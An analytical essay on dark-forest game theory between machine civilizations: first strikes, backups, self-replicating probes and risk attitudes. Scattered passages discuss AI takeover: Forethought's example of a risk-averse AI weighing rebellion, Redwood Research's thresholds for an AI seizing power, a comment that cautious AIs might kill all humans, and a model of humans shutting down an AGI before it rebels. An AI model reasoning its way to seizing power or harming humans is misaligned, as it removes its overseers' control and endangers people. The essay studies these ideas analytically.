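Retaliation is still not certain. The weapons may have come from a launch site far from the attacker's home, leaving survivors without a target. Korhonen also notes that survivors might prefer to stay quiet, since a counterattack would attract attention to them again. A machine civilization could give its copies standing orders to retaliate anyway, but the orders would deter only an attacker that suspected such copies existed. An attacker that knows its neighbour is a machine civilization has good reason to suspect that copies exist.

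The table also assumes that the attacker has half its future to lose. An attacker with a thousand sites might lose only ten of them, or 1 percent, to the survivors. Korhonen suggests that the threat of losing between 1 and 10 percent of everything may be enough to deter an attacker, partly because the ten largest American cities hold about 8 percent of the country's population. But people are irreplaceable, whereas a civilization with current backups of everything at its ten lost sites might hardly care about losing them. With *r* at 0.01, even certain retaliation adds only 0.01 to the losses from striking, and the total of 0.031 is well below 0.10.

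However, the attacker's own copies also protect it from its neighbour. If the neighbour could never destroy more than ten of those thousand sites, *h* would be at most 0.01 even if the neighbour were certainly hostile, and a strike would again be a mistake. When both sides have spread widely, neither has much to fear from leaving the other alone. The danger is greater when a widely spread civilization has a neighbour with only one site that could later grow strong enough to take half of what the civilization has. If there is a 20 percent chance of that, *h* is 0.10, and the neighbour is still easy to destroy.

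### Flaws that every copy shares

Identical copies share the same software weaknesses, so a single exploit might disable the whole civilization. The malicious broadcast in Naudé's argument would be one way to deliver it. If the copies stayed in contact, they might even pass the code on to sites the attacker had never found.

Let *f* be the chance that the attacker has an exploit that works everywhere. Its chance of leaving no survivors is then

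*s* = *f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰

which is almost exactly *f*. A 5 percent chance of a universal exploit makes total success more than a thousand times likelier, but the expected loss from retaliation is still 0.475. With the illustrative values, the attacker would have to be at least 84 percent sure of its exploit, which would be hard to achieve against software it had only observed from a distance. But if it captured one probe, it could test the exploit on that copy until it worked. Every identical probe a civilization sends out is another chance for somebody to capture one.

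The obvious defence is variety. If a civilization divides its copies among ten independently designed families, and an attacker has a 50 percent chance of finding a fatal flaw in any given family, the chance of finding one in all ten is about one in a thousand. The designs would have to be independent, though, and a single AI that wrote all ten might make the same mistake in each. The families would also need to share goals but as little else as possible, which may be difficult if a machine's goals are stored across the same connections as the rest of its knowledge.

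Some sites could also turn off their receivers. A site that never listens can't catch malicious code, but it also can't receive repairs or learn that its civilization has made peace.

### The window before a civilization spreads

A strike that destroys 990 of a thousand sites accomplishes very little. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) assumes that a probe needs about 500 years to copy itself and another 500 to reach a star five light years away. If each site makes one copy every thousand years, ten survivors would again number more than a thousand in about 7,000 years, and the civilization would now know it had an enemy. Biological survivors could recover quickly too. Korhonen imagines 5,000 people repopulating Earth, growing by 1 percent a year and reaching seven billion in little more than 700 years. At that rate it would take about 1,400 years, which is still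 a very short time for a patient attacker.

A self-copying civilization can regrow after an attack that destroys only part of it. This discourages partial attacks, but it also makes small targets worth attacking. A single probe near an uninhabited star could become a thousand sites in 10,000 years, so a civilization that fears its neighbour has reason to fear even the neighbour's smallest outpost.

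The best time to strike is before the neighbour starts to spread. American planners faced a similar deadline in 1954, when a study group briefed President Eisenhower on a proposal to provoke war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the continental United States. The advocates of restraint won, which Korhonen attributes to moral and political objections and the near certainty that some Soviet warheads would get through.

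Interstellar distances make it hard to strike within such a window. Korhonen thinks humanity will probably have a permanent foothold in space within 100 to 200 years, and Ivliev tentatively puts self-sustaining industry beyond Earth 50 to 200 years away. If a civilization takes 200 years to spread after it first becomes detectable, even an attacker whose weapons travel at almost the speed of light must be within 100 light years to detect it and hit it in time. If the weapons travel at a tenth of the speed of light, the limit is about 18 light years. Only about 60 of the 10,000 or so star systems within 100 light years of Earth are that close.

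An attacker could get around this by looking for living planets instead of technology, since an atmosphere altered by life might give it hundreds of millions of years of warning. It could also station automated sentinels in every system in advance, which self-copying would make practical. But Korhonen sees Earth's survival as evidence against both. An ancient hostile civilization would have had plenty of time to plant sentinels, and waiting for its victims to develop technology would be a poor strategy.

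A young civilization that understands its position will want to spread quickly, but its first launches may alarm an undecided neighbour. Korhonen warns that the ability to travel between stars can look like a threat, because any fast spacecraft is also a weapon. Slow, light probes should be less provocative. One of Ivliev's probes would hit a planet with the energy of about 11 kilotons of TNT, somewhat less than the Hiroshima bomb. But a probe that can copy itself could do much more damage after landing than on impact.

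### More sites and more chances of discovery

The more sites a civilization copies itself to, the more chances others have to notice one. If each of a thousand sites has an independent 0.1 percent chance of discovery, there is about a 63 percent chance that somebody finds at least one.

In the hiding test, this higher chance of discovery comes with a smaller loss if found. If an enemy destroys only what it finds, a civilization with one such site and a civilization with a thousand both expect to lose 0.1 percent of everything they have, but the larger one loses a site at a time and is very unlikely to lose them all. That holds only if finding one site doesn't reveal the others. A captured probe with a map of the network could turn a small loss into a total one, so a civilization that has spread out should take particular care to conceal the links between its sites. Each site might store the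 locations of only two or three others.

In the earlier example, backups met Ivliev's condition, *pV* > *c*, but were still a mistake because they added more risk of a fatal attack than they removed from other causes. Backups can make sense if most attacks don't reach every copy. Suppose a civilization without backups faces a 1 percent risk of a fatal catastrophe and a 5 percent risk of a fatal attack. Sending out probes raises the risk of attack to 7 percent, but only one attack in ten reaches every copy. The total risk of destruction falls from about 6 percent to 0.7 percent, so the backups are well worth making even though they attract attention.

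### Copies that change

In 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman argued that no sensible civilization would build self-replicating probes, because the machines would spread like a virus, endanger their makers and every species they met, and consume a large part of the galaxy's raw materials. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) notes that they reached this conclusion by assuming much faster replication than Tipler had.

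Their argument works only if every civilization shows restraint. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, doubts this is possible because civilizations are rarely united and a small group could eventually build the probes on its own. Ivliev replies that the danger comes from uncontrolled replication, and that a civilization could set limits and inspect its sites. It could also avoid the problem by building all its backups at home instead of having probes copy themselves. At one launch a year, a thousand years of launches would give it a thousand sites once the last backup arrived.

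Wiley thinks the risk of runaway replication is tiny. Exploring the galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, one for each star, while a human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Wiley concludes that even if engineers did no better than evolution, the risk for the whole galaxy would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer. The estimate assumes that copying a probe is no more error-prone than dividing a cell, and it includes only the copies needed to fill the galaxy. If 100 billion machines then replaced themselves every 10,000 years, they would make 10¹⁶ copies in a billion years, as many as the cell divisions in a human lifetime.

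Majority voting could keep the probes' blueprint accurate, just as it could preserve a civilization's goals. If the blueprint were as long as the goals in that example and had the same error rate, nine copies would keep the chance of even one wrong bit over 100 billion replications to about one in 80,000. Over 10¹⁶ replications, an error would become likely with nine copies, but eleven would reduce the chance to about one in 200,000.

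Kowald's concern is with hardware, which can deteriorate while every bit of the software stays intact. A probe with slightly inaccurate tools builds a probe with slightly worse ones. In his simple model, a probe's quality after *n* generations is

*S* = *q*ⁿ

where *q* is the share of quality that survives each replication. He sets *q* at 0.95 and assumes that a probe can no longer reproduce once its quality falls below 10 percent, which happens after 45 generations. Replication also slows as quality declines. The probes reach 100 light years in 29,000 years and take another 114,000 to reach 200, and they never get beyond 225.

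Kowald acknowledges that probes could copy themselves more accurately, just as living cells keep their errors stable. He thinks nobody would build such probes, because careful copying takes longer and builders who live a few thousand years at most have little interest in distant stars. A machine civilization that plans over millions of years would have no such reason to accept less accurate copies. It could also stop errors from building up by having each probe measure its parts against something that is the same everywhere, such as a wavelength of light, instead of relying on its parent's worn gauges.

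Even Kowald's deteriorating probes would be enough to deter an attacker. At the density Ivliev uses, more than 100,000 star systems lie within 225 light years, and the 18 sites that made a strike unprofitable in the table could all lie within about 12 light years. But the outermost probes would be barely able to copy themselves, so survivors there might be unable to rebuild.

Selection is a harder problem for error correction. Checking takes time, so a probe that loses the ability to check itself may copy faster. If its descendants reproduce 1 percent more per generation than probes that still check themselves, and the two groups start at equal size, they will outnumber those probes by about 20,000 to one after a thousand generations. A single failure of the checking system could therefore matter more than millions of ordinary errors it catches.

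As a further safeguard, Ellery and Eiben propose in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* making self-replicating machines on the Moon depend on sodium and chlorine from Earth, so that people could stop them by cutting off the supply. This would not work around another star. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) considers a replication counter modelled on the caps of human chromosomes, which shorten with each division and stop most cells from dividing after about 50 divisions. Cancer cells can rebuild the caps and keep dividing, and Ellery finds that machine counters would be vulnerable to similar runaway replication.

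The makers could instead keep the ability to shut down every site by remote command. But a command that every copy must obey is a shared flaw that an attacker would want to find, so this safeguard against runaway copies could weaken the protection that copies give against a first strike.

### Predators among the probes

A mutation could make a probe treat other probes as raw material. Forgan thinks this would probably be the most energy-efficient way for a probe to copy itself. Some writers have suggested that such predators could explain why nobody has seen any probes.

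Forgan tested the idea by applying standard predator-prey equations to a network of 500 stars with probes travelling between them. Depending on the settings, the populations cycled or stabilized, but large numbers of prey survived. In a test with a single star that could support 20,000 prey, about a thousand remained. Predators could therefore destroy 95 percent of a civilization's probes and still leave enough to sustain the population.

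Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, found a serious problem with this model. Forgan's predators starve without prey, as foxes do without rabbits, but a mutant probe would probably still be able to mine asteroids. With *x* as the number of original probes and *y* as the number of mutants, their version is

rate of change of *x* = *αx* − *βxy* − *Bx*

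rate of change of *y* = *δxy* − *γy* + *Ay* + *Bx*

The originals multiply by mining (*αx*) and lose members to predatory mutants (*βxy*) and to occasional mutation (*Bx*). The mutants multiply by eating originals (*δxy*) and by mining (*Ay*), and lose some members to breakdowns (*γy*). As long as mining outpaces breakdowns, the mutants keep multiplying even with no originals left to eat. Eventually they destroy originals faster than the originals can reproduce, and the originals die out.

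This model does not include distance. Wiley argues that predators could not catch probes that were always moving outward at full speed, since the predators would also have to stop and reproduce. Together, the two arguments suggest that mutants might take over the settled interior while the originals kept spreading at the frontier, at least until they ran out of new stars.

Chen and colleagues regard the mutants' success as a good result, because probes of some kind still explore the galaxy. A civilization that wanted its own goals to survive would disagree. Its neighbours would also have reason to worry, because proof that a civilization has peaceful goals does not show that its probes still share them. A peaceful but careless neighbour could therefore have a high *h*.

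### Weapons that copy themselves

A civilization might also build self-replicating predators on purpose. They could search system after system for a neighbour's hidden copies, raising *s* where ordinary weapons would fail. The attacker would have to build only the first few, so *c* would stay small.

The hunters might also attack the civilization that built them. Suppose they raise the chance of leaving no survivors to 99 percent, even against a thousand sites. With the first section's illustrative values, the expected loss from striking is 0.026, compared with 0.10 from leaving the neighbour alone, so the strike is still worthwhile if the hunters have less than about a 7 percent chance of destroying their makers. Good error correction might keep the chance of an accidental mutation far below that.

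Chen and colleagues warn against a safeguard that stops a probe from gathering resources when it can no longer recognize its own kind. Linking recognition to resource gathering makes it more likely that one mutation will affect both, and might produce a predator that eats only the original probes. An explorer can keep the two functions separate, but a weapon can't, because its purpose is to recognize one kind of machine and destroy it.

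The victim might also change the hunters deliberately. Error correction protects against random damage, but a victim that captured a hunter could study its design, remove the safeguards and build a version with a different target. The attacker would then face a weapon made to find every hidden copy of a civilization, so having many copies of itself would no longer guarantee its survival.

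## How attitudes to risk and resources decide between fighting and settling

The strike comparison assumes that a one-in-ten chance of losing everything is only as bad as the certain loss of a tenth. Agents can disagree about this, and their attitudes to risk can decide whether two civilizations fight.

Suppose a civilization can settle with its neighbour and be certain to keep half of the resources they can both reach, or fight, with a 60 percent chance of getting all of them and a 40 percent chance of getting nothing. If its satisfaction grows in proportion to its resources, it values the settlement at 0.50 and the war at 0.60, so it fights. Such a civilization is risk-neutral, because only the average outcome matters to it. A civilization that values resources by their square root gets √0.5, or about 0.71, from the settlement and 0.60 from the war, so it settles. It is risk-averse, which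 means it accepts a lower average in exchange for more certainty.

The square-root agent still wants a great deal. An easily satisfied agent gets nearly everything it wants from a modest share. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes that companies train AI systems to be risk-averse, describes such an agent with the formula

satisfaction = 1 − *e*⁻ᵏʷ

where *w* is the agent's wealth and *k* sets how quickly it has enough. The table measures *w* as a share of all reachable resources and sets *k* at 50. It shows how likely total victory would have to be before each agent gave up a secure share to fight for everything.

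| Secure share | Proportional agent | Square-root agent | Easily satisfied agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% | over 99.9% |

A third kind of agent wants above all to last as long as possible. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) defines a survival-driven agent as one that picks the action with the highest probability of survival. This agent, called survival-first below, would take the secure half, or a secure hundredth if it could live on that. An agent that instead maximizes its average lifespan may behave like the proportional agent, since twice the fuel could keep a machine running for twice as long.

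### How risk aversion widens the room for a deal

In the bargaining model described earlier, two risk-neutral sides could nearly always find a division they both preferred to war. *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a lecture on that model, varies their attitudes to risk. In the lecture, side A has a 40 percent chance of winning, and war reduces each side's satisfaction by 0.2.

| Value each side puts on a share *x* | Least that A will accept | Most that B will let A have |
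|---|---|---|
| √*x* | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| *x* | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| *x*^1.5 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| *x*² | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The last two rows describe risk-seeking agents, which value the second half of the resources more than the first. In the last row, A demands more than B will give, so no division can prevent a war. Fearon points out that risk-averse sides can find a division they both prefer to war even when war destroys nothing. In this example, two square-root agents could then agree on any share for A between 0.16 and 0.64.

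Fearon compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception. Machines could be far more extreme. In *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, Yass (2024) imagines an AI whose satisfaction doubles with every extra unit of resources. It owns the whole world except one house, whose occupant has a bomb that would destroy the accessible universe. No threat of a second strike could deter such an AI. It attacks even with a one-in-80-billion chance of success, because the tiny gain in territory would multiply its satisfaction by far more than 80 billion.

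Goals that only complete control can satisfy have a similar effect. If a machine needs every star in a region for a single calculation, half of them are worth nothing to it, so any chance of victory is better than any division. Two such machines could still draw lots. With the lecture's numbers, a lottery that gave A a 40 percent chance of everything would be worth 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B, while war would be worth 0.2 to A and 0.4 to B. But conceding might mean that the losing machine has to switch itself off, and according to Clifton, the loser of a lottery has no reason to concede unless something already binds it to the result.

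Dividing stars is also harder than dividing money, because stars make their owner stronger. In another model, Fearon found that a state may lose its holdings through a series of small concessions without a war. This requires that neither side is risk-seeking, that they can divide the resources as finely as they like, and that no small transfer causes a jump in either side's chance of winning a war. A star system that contained most of a region's weapons-grade material could cause such a jump, and its owner might fight to keep it.

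### Why fear of extinction doesn't settle the matter

A civilization terrified of extinction does better to leave its neighbour alone if striking is more likely to lead to its own extinction. Suppose it regards extinction as *K* times worse than a proportional agent would. If leaving the neighbour alone carries a 2 percent chance of extinction and striking carries 6 percent, because of survivors and witnesses, it compares 2*K* with 6*K*, so restraint is better however large *K* is.

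A large *K* makes everything that isn't lethal irrelevant. If leaving a neighbour alone carried a 2.1 percent risk of extinction and attacking it carried a 2.0 percent risk, a survival-first civilization would destroy even a very valuable trading partner. If the risks were reversed, it would leave even a dangerous rival alone. Nobody could estimate such risks that precisely, so its neighbours would have trouble predicting what it would do.

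Fear has a much clearer effect on hiding, because concealment mostly uses up output that a civilization doesn't need to survive. In the first section's example, a civilization could give up 1 percent of its output to cut its chance of being found by 10 percentage points. If being found carries a 5 percent risk of extinction, concealment prevents an expected loss of only 0.5 percent, so a proportional agent wouldn't hide. A civilization that regards extinction as ten times worse would count that loss as 5 percent and hide. A survival-first civilization would give up almost anything it didn't need to stay alive.

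Ordinary risk aversion favours whichever option avoids the worst outcome, and sometimes that option is to strike. Using the first section's numbers, suppose the neighbour has a 10 percent chance of destroying the civilization, whereas survivors of a strike would take only half of its future. Losing half reduces a square-root agent's satisfaction by only 29 percent, so it will strike if its chance of leaving no survivors is at least about 73 percent. A proportional agent needs 84 percent.

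If the dangers are reversed, the neighbour has a 20 percent chance of taking half of the civilization's future, and any survivors of a strike have an even chance of destroying the civilization. When nine in ten strikes leave no survivors, a proportional agent compares 0.10 with 0.071, as before, and strikes. The square-root agent compares 0.059 with about 0.071 and does not strike.

Forethought considers a related worry, that a risk-averse AI might seize power to prevent a catastrophe. In its example, there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and the AI could prevent it by rebelling, which has a 50 percent chance of success. If the AI cooperates instead, it has a 51 percent chance of receiving a small payment, which it can use to make a catastrophe slightly less bad. Rebellion leaves a 10 percent chance of the full catastrophe and cooperation leaves 9.8 percent, so the AI cooperates. The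 result depends on Forethought's formula, under which the AI counts a catastrophe reduced by the small payment as about one fiftieth as bad as the full one.

For a civilization, backups would serve as the payment, since they ensure that something survives an attack even though they don't prevent it. The argument doesn't help a civilization without backups, because nothing can soften the loss if it goes extinct. One commenter on Yass's essay suspects that some cautious AIs would consider killing all humans immediately more reliable than letting them live and perhaps build a dangerous weapon. This is Liu's argument for striking a weak neighbour, and it works only if killing really is more reliable.

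### Very small chances of losing everything

Forethought's formula caps an agent's satisfaction at 1 but sets no lower limit. One of Forethought's example AIs likes blue paperclips and hates red ones, with *k* set at 0.01 per paperclip. It scores 2,000 red paperclips at 1 − *e*²⁰, or about −485 million, so a one-in-100-million chance of getting them counts as about −4.85. The AI would therefore give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid that chance.

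A civilization with such preferences could attack its neighbour over a danger too small to measure, or refuse to attack because of a one-in-100-million chance of provoking something worse, depending on which remote disaster it happened to think of.

Proportional agents have a similar problem with very large gains. Suppose a civilization has a 1/2 chance of eventually using 2 galaxies, a 1/4 chance of using 4, a 1/8 chance of using 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the average, so the total is infinite. If striking and restraint both leave some chance of such a future, both have infinite expected value and the agent can't compare them. For the square-root agent the total is about 2.4, but it becomes infinite too if the numbers of galaxies are 4, 16, 64 and so on.

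The strike comparison avoids this by measuring every loss as a share of the civilization's future, so a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction never adds more than a billionth to *h*. Preferences with both a ceiling and a floor would protect an agent in the same way. Forethought recommends a ceiling because, without one, some possible prize would always be large enough to make an AI rebel, however small its chance of success.

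A civilization could instead ignore any danger whose probability is below some threshold, such as one in a million. But a yearly danger below the threshold can add up to a large one over millions of years, so the rule gives different answers depending on whether the civilization applies it to one year or to its whole future.

### What would give a machine its attitude to risk

Diminishing returns may make civilizations more cautious. Vallstrom expects each additional star to be worth less than the last, and Yass thinks most agents will face diminishing returns because they do the most worthwhile things first. An agent that wants to make as many copies of something as possible is an exception, since the billionth copy counts as much as the first.

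Designers might also choose an AI's attitude to risk. Forethought suggests training AI systems on gambles with real money and letting them spend their winnings. With risk aversion *k* set to 0.01 per dollar, an AI trained this way would prefer a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the whole universe. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) found that caution learned on small bets partly extends to enormous ones, but not yet consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe.

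Forethought argues that an AI would have no reason to abandon this attitude on reflection, because its choices are consistent and nobody could exploit them with a series of bets. The AI also wouldn't become bolder as it grew richer, whereas a square-root agent would. A square-root agent with one star would refuse a 55 percent chance of gaining a star against a 45 percent chance of losing one, but it would accept the same bet if it had a thousand stars. A growing civilization with square-root preferences could therefore become steadily more willing to fight small wars.

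Training could also produce the opposite attitude by accident. Clifton warns that if developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can benefit from harming others even at some loss to itself. Such spite makes war more attractive, because the agent counts its enemy's losses as gains.

Selection among civilizations is harder to predict. Commenters on Yass's essay expect risk-seeking machines to gamble until they have lost everything, which would make them rare. But civilizations that gamble could be rare and still own most of the resources. Suppose a thousand proportional civilizations each take the gamble from the start of this section, a 60 percent chance of doubling what they have, ten times in a row. Only about six would survive, but each would have 1,024 times its original holdings, so together they would own about six times as much as a thousand cautious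 civilizations that never gambled.

Having many copies can also affect a civilization's attitude to risk, because it may not mind losing some of them. Suppose a thousand sites each choose between a secure half of their local resources and an independent 60 percent chance of all of them. If each site cares only about itself and values resources by their square root, each settles. If the sites care only about their combined total, they all fight, because fighting gives them very close to 60 percent of everything and √0.6 is more than √0.5. Forethought notes that this argument doesn't apply to agents that use its recommended formula, because they dislike a set of independent gambles if they dislike each one. The argument also fails if one provoked enemy could attack every site, because the losses would then come together. So a widely copied civilization might be reckless in local wars but still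 very careful about a war that could destroy it.

### Easily satisfied neighbours

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI's aggression depends on how it values cooperation compared with both successful and failed aggression. He suggested building systems whose demands for resources would be easy to satisfy. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* similarly argues that in an age of abundance, the losses from a conflict could easily outweigh the small extra benefit of a grossly unequal share.

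Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* adds that such an AI must also trust the arrangement to last. Suppose developers give an AI 99 percent of what it wants, and it thinks there is a 95 percent chance they will keep doing so. It has no reason to seize power unless its chance of success is above about 94 percent. If it thinks there is only a 60 percent chance they will keep doing so, that threshold falls to about 59 percent.

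An easily satisfied civilization already has what it needs, but it has to trust its neighbour not to take it. If it sees a 10 percent chance that the neighbour eventually will, and a strike would give it a 95 percent chance of keeping its home, it should strike. Modest wants remove greed as a motive for war but not fear, and in this respect the civilization makes nearly the same calculation as one that puts survival first.

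A complex machine also might not be satisfied so easily. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* piece *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* argues that an AI would have many different preferences, and that a single insatiable one is enough to make it want the rest of the universe. People, for example, need only so much oxygen but may want to keep improving the world forever.

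A civilization that wants all resources may still be unwilling to fight for them. Suppose that 99 percent of its satisfaction comes from goals it can achieve at home, and the other 1 percent grows in proportion to its share of all resources. If it holds a tenth of them, its satisfaction is 0.991, and it won't risk its home unless its chance of winning is above 99.1 percent. But if it has hidden backups that would fulfil its goals at home whatever happened, it risks only the part of its satisfaction that depends on its share of resources, and it will fight for everything if its chance of winning is above 10 percent.

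Redwood Research describes the same danger in an AI with 90 percent modest and 10 percent ambitious preferences. Once the modest preferences are satisfied, the ambitious ones determine what the AI does, though it would still have more to lose from being caught than a wholly ambitious AI. Redwood Research and Forethought also accept that their proposals offer little protection against an AI that is almost certain of success. An old civilization facing a young one may be in that position, and only the possibility of unobserved parties would give it a reason to hesitate.

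Wanting few resources protects a civilization from attack only if others know about it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models humans deciding whether to trust an AGI or try to shut it down before it can rebel. Peace can be stable if the AGI would gain less from confrontation than from cooperation, because the humans can anticipate that and have no reason to act first. Otherwise, the only stable outcome is conflict. A civilization that visibly stays at one star for a million years, despite being able to take more, gives its neighbours some evidence that one star is enough for it, which it could not do while hiding.

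## Whether superintelligence removes the uncertainty about others

Many of the calculations so far depend on probabilities that are very hard to estimate, such as the chance that a neighbour is hostile or that somebody will notice an attack. A superintelligence should estimate them better than people can. If its estimates were good enough, it might escape the dark forest, since changkun's version of the argument can fail once civilizations can tell whether their neighbours are hostile.

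Better thinking helps when evidence has already arrived and a less capable mind would misread it. Suppose a civilization puts the chance that its neighbour is hostile at 10 percent, and a faint pattern in radio traffic appears in 60 percent of hostile civilizations but only 20 percent of peaceful ones. A mind that can't recognize the pattern stays at 10 percent, while one that can moves to 25 percent if the pattern is present and about 5 percent if it is absent. With the first section's illustrative values, a strike is worthwhile above about 7 percent, so the mind that recognizes the pattern would find a strike worthwhile if the pattern is present but not if it is absent. If the pattern were equally common in both kinds of civilization, even understanding it perfectly would leave the estimate at 10 percent.

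Even a superintelligence can't work out other facts, because no signal containing them has arrived. Light from a neighbour 100 light years away shows it as it was a century ago, and a civilization that nobody has detected might be anywhere.

### Fear without a shared language

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, doubt that greater intelligence would be enough to translate a message from another civilization. They rely on an influential view in the philosophy of language that words get their meaning from their use in a context. A traveller can learn an unknown language by watching what its speakers do and trying out guesses on them, but a message from another star comes without any context, and each question may take centuries to answer. Two civilizations could therefore exchange signals without communicating anything, and fear might push them into a Hobbesian trap.

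The trap depends on risk dominance. Imagine that each side gets 10 if both hold back and 4 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 8 and the other side gets 0. Peace is stable, since attacking a peaceful neighbour lowers the attacker's payoff from 10 to 8, but mutual attack is stable too. A side that has no idea what the other will do, and treats both possibilities as equally likely, expects 5 from holding back and 6 from attacking. This makes attacking the risk-dominant choice, even though both sides would prefer peace. With these payoffs, attacking has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance that the other side attacks is above one third.

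Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact is an underestimated threat to humanity's existence, and that spreading the location of an alien civilization would be dangerous. They do not recommend a first strike, which they say might be premature.

Superintelligence alone wouldn't remove their obstacle, which is a lack of interaction. However, a machine civilization could send a working copy of one of its minds, as the section on stable values described. The recipients could question the copy and watch how it behaved without waiting centuries for each answer. This might solve the translation problem, but the recipients would still have to decide whether the copy was genuine.

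*Place Your Bets* (Koberlein, 2023) summarizes the philosopher Steven Firth's different reason for rejecting the trap. Firth thinks the trap arises because both sides would rather be safe than sorry. He also thinks we would know a lot about any civilization we contacted, because it would have evolved in the same physical universe and could not have developed technology without cooperating. Both sides would also have much to gain from exchanging information, and would probably know it. In the example above, if mutual peace is worth 20 to each side instead of 10, attacking is the better choice only when the chance of being attacked is above 75 percent.

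Firth's inference from evolution is weaker for an AI-successor civilization. Its builders must have cooperated with each other, but the AI that replaced them may not have inherited their habits. Cooperation within a civilization is also weak evidence of how it treats outsiders.

### Reasoning about a neighbour's reasoning

A superintelligence could also try to work out what its neighbour is thinking, including what the neighbour thinks about it. In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated civilizations that reason this way to different depths.

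In the model, civilizations sit on a square map. Each has a technology level between 0 and 1, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A higher level lets a civilization see and attack over longer distances, and above about 0.96 it can reach the whole map. At each step, one randomly chosen civilization can attack, make itself harder to see, or do nothing. An attack always destroys a weaker target within reach and never destroys a stronger one.

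In Kuusela and Roy's model, being destroyed has a value of −1. They call a civilization "selfish" if it gives attacking a value of 0, and "weakly universalist" if it gives attacking a value of −0.1. The civilizations reason at one of two levels. At level 1, a civilization assumes the other acts at random. At level 2, it assumes the other reasons at level 1.

In the first experiment, the value of attacking varied from −0.2 to 0.1. Attacks were rare when the value was negative. When it was positive, about half of all actions were attacks, because the stronger civilization attacked nearly every time it had a turn.

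The later experiments put a strong civilization next to a weaker one that might overtake it, a small-scale version of Liu's technological explosion. The table shows what the strong civilization did.

| What the strong civilization assumes about the weak one | Selfish | Weakly universalist |
|---|---|---|
| It acts at random (level 1) | Always attacks if it might be overtaken | Attacks more often the surer it is of being overtaken |
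| It reasons, and its motives are known (level 2) | Always attacks | Never attacks |
| It reasons, and has a 50% chance of being selfish (level 2) | Not tested | Attacks up to about 23% of the time |

The right-hand column changes between levels 1 and 2 because a neighbour that acts at random might attack for no reason once it is strong enough, while a weakly universalist neighbour that reasons has nothing to gain by attacking a civilization it has already overtaken, which can no longer hurt it. A selfish neighbour loses nothing by attacking, so doubt about a neighbour's motives brings the danger back.

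The paper's title is therefore slightly misleading. When motives were known, deeper reasoning made weakly universalist civilizations more peaceful, and doubt about motives brought attacks back. The size of that effect is uncertain, since the margin of error on each estimate was almost 25 percentage points. But the effect is probably real, because in the four settings where the strong civilization was most certain it would be overtaken, it attacked between 14 and 23 percent of the time when it doubted the other's motives and never attacked when it knew them.

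Doubt about motives had a larger effect on hiding. Weak civilizations that were weakly universalist chose to hide at most 8 percent of the time when motives were known, and 30 to 50 percent when they were not.

A superintelligence could reason far beyond level 2. In Kuusela and Roy's method, the number of models a civilization needs grows quickly with the depth of its reasoning and the number of its neighbours. With ten neighbours, two levels take 111 models and five levels take 111,111, which a powerful machine could manage. It is unclear whether deeper reasoning would make it more peaceful, because selfish civilizations attacked at both levels. Each civilization in the model also assumes the other reasons one level less deeply, so two civilizations that reason equally deeply always misjudge each other.

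Kuusela and Roy also leave out the kinds of ignorance that reasoning can't reduce. In their experiments, two civilizations know each other's locations, and observations and attacks arrive instantly. They suggest that future work should study civilizations that are unsure who else is there.

### What one visible neighbour suggests

Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that the presence of other civilizations could prevent the trap. If civilizations were extremely rare, finding one nearby would be an odd coincidence, so finding one suggests that many others exist unobserved. If so many exist and we are still here, something may be stopping them from attacking. A civilization that reasons this way has less to fear from its neighbour, and if both reason this way, neither has a reason to attack first.

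A civilization that finds one neighbour can soundly infer that there are many. Suppose it thinks the galaxy is equally likely to be crowded or nearly empty, and that its chance of seeing a neighbour is 50 percent in a crowded galaxy and 1 percent in a nearly empty one. Once it sees a neighbour, it should be 98 percent sure that the galaxy is crowded.

A neighbour's survival is stronger evidence of restraint the longer others could have seen it. If nothing restrained attackers, and each visible civilization had a one-in-10,000 chance of being destroyed each year, about 90 percent would survive for a thousand years, but fewer than one in 20,000 would survive for 100,000 years. The survival of a neighbour that has been easily visible for 100,000 years is therefore good evidence of restraint, while a neighbour that began broadcasting a few centuries ago provides almost none.

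Jebari and Asker's argument doesn't depend on what the restraint is, but a civilization deciding whether to strike would need to know. If attackers fear witnesses, a civilization that strikes gives up the protection it has had. If interstellar weapons don't work, a strike would fail, but the neighbour would also pose little threat. If civilizations survive only because they are well hidden, they have no protection from whoever finds them first.

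Unobserved civilizations can also be a reason for caution. Chao Yu argued in 2015, as Dam recounts, that a civilization which discovers another should stay hidden, as Liu advises, and reduce contact. Yu rejects Liu's advice to strike, because more advanced civilizations might notice the attack and come looking for the attacker.

### A list that is never complete

Dam turns this concern into a theorem. Dam examined sixteen earlier treatments of the decision to strike, and ten of them assume that a civilization knows everyone who might act. Dam instead assumes that a civilization can never be certain of this, even if it has good reason to think that nobody else is nearby.

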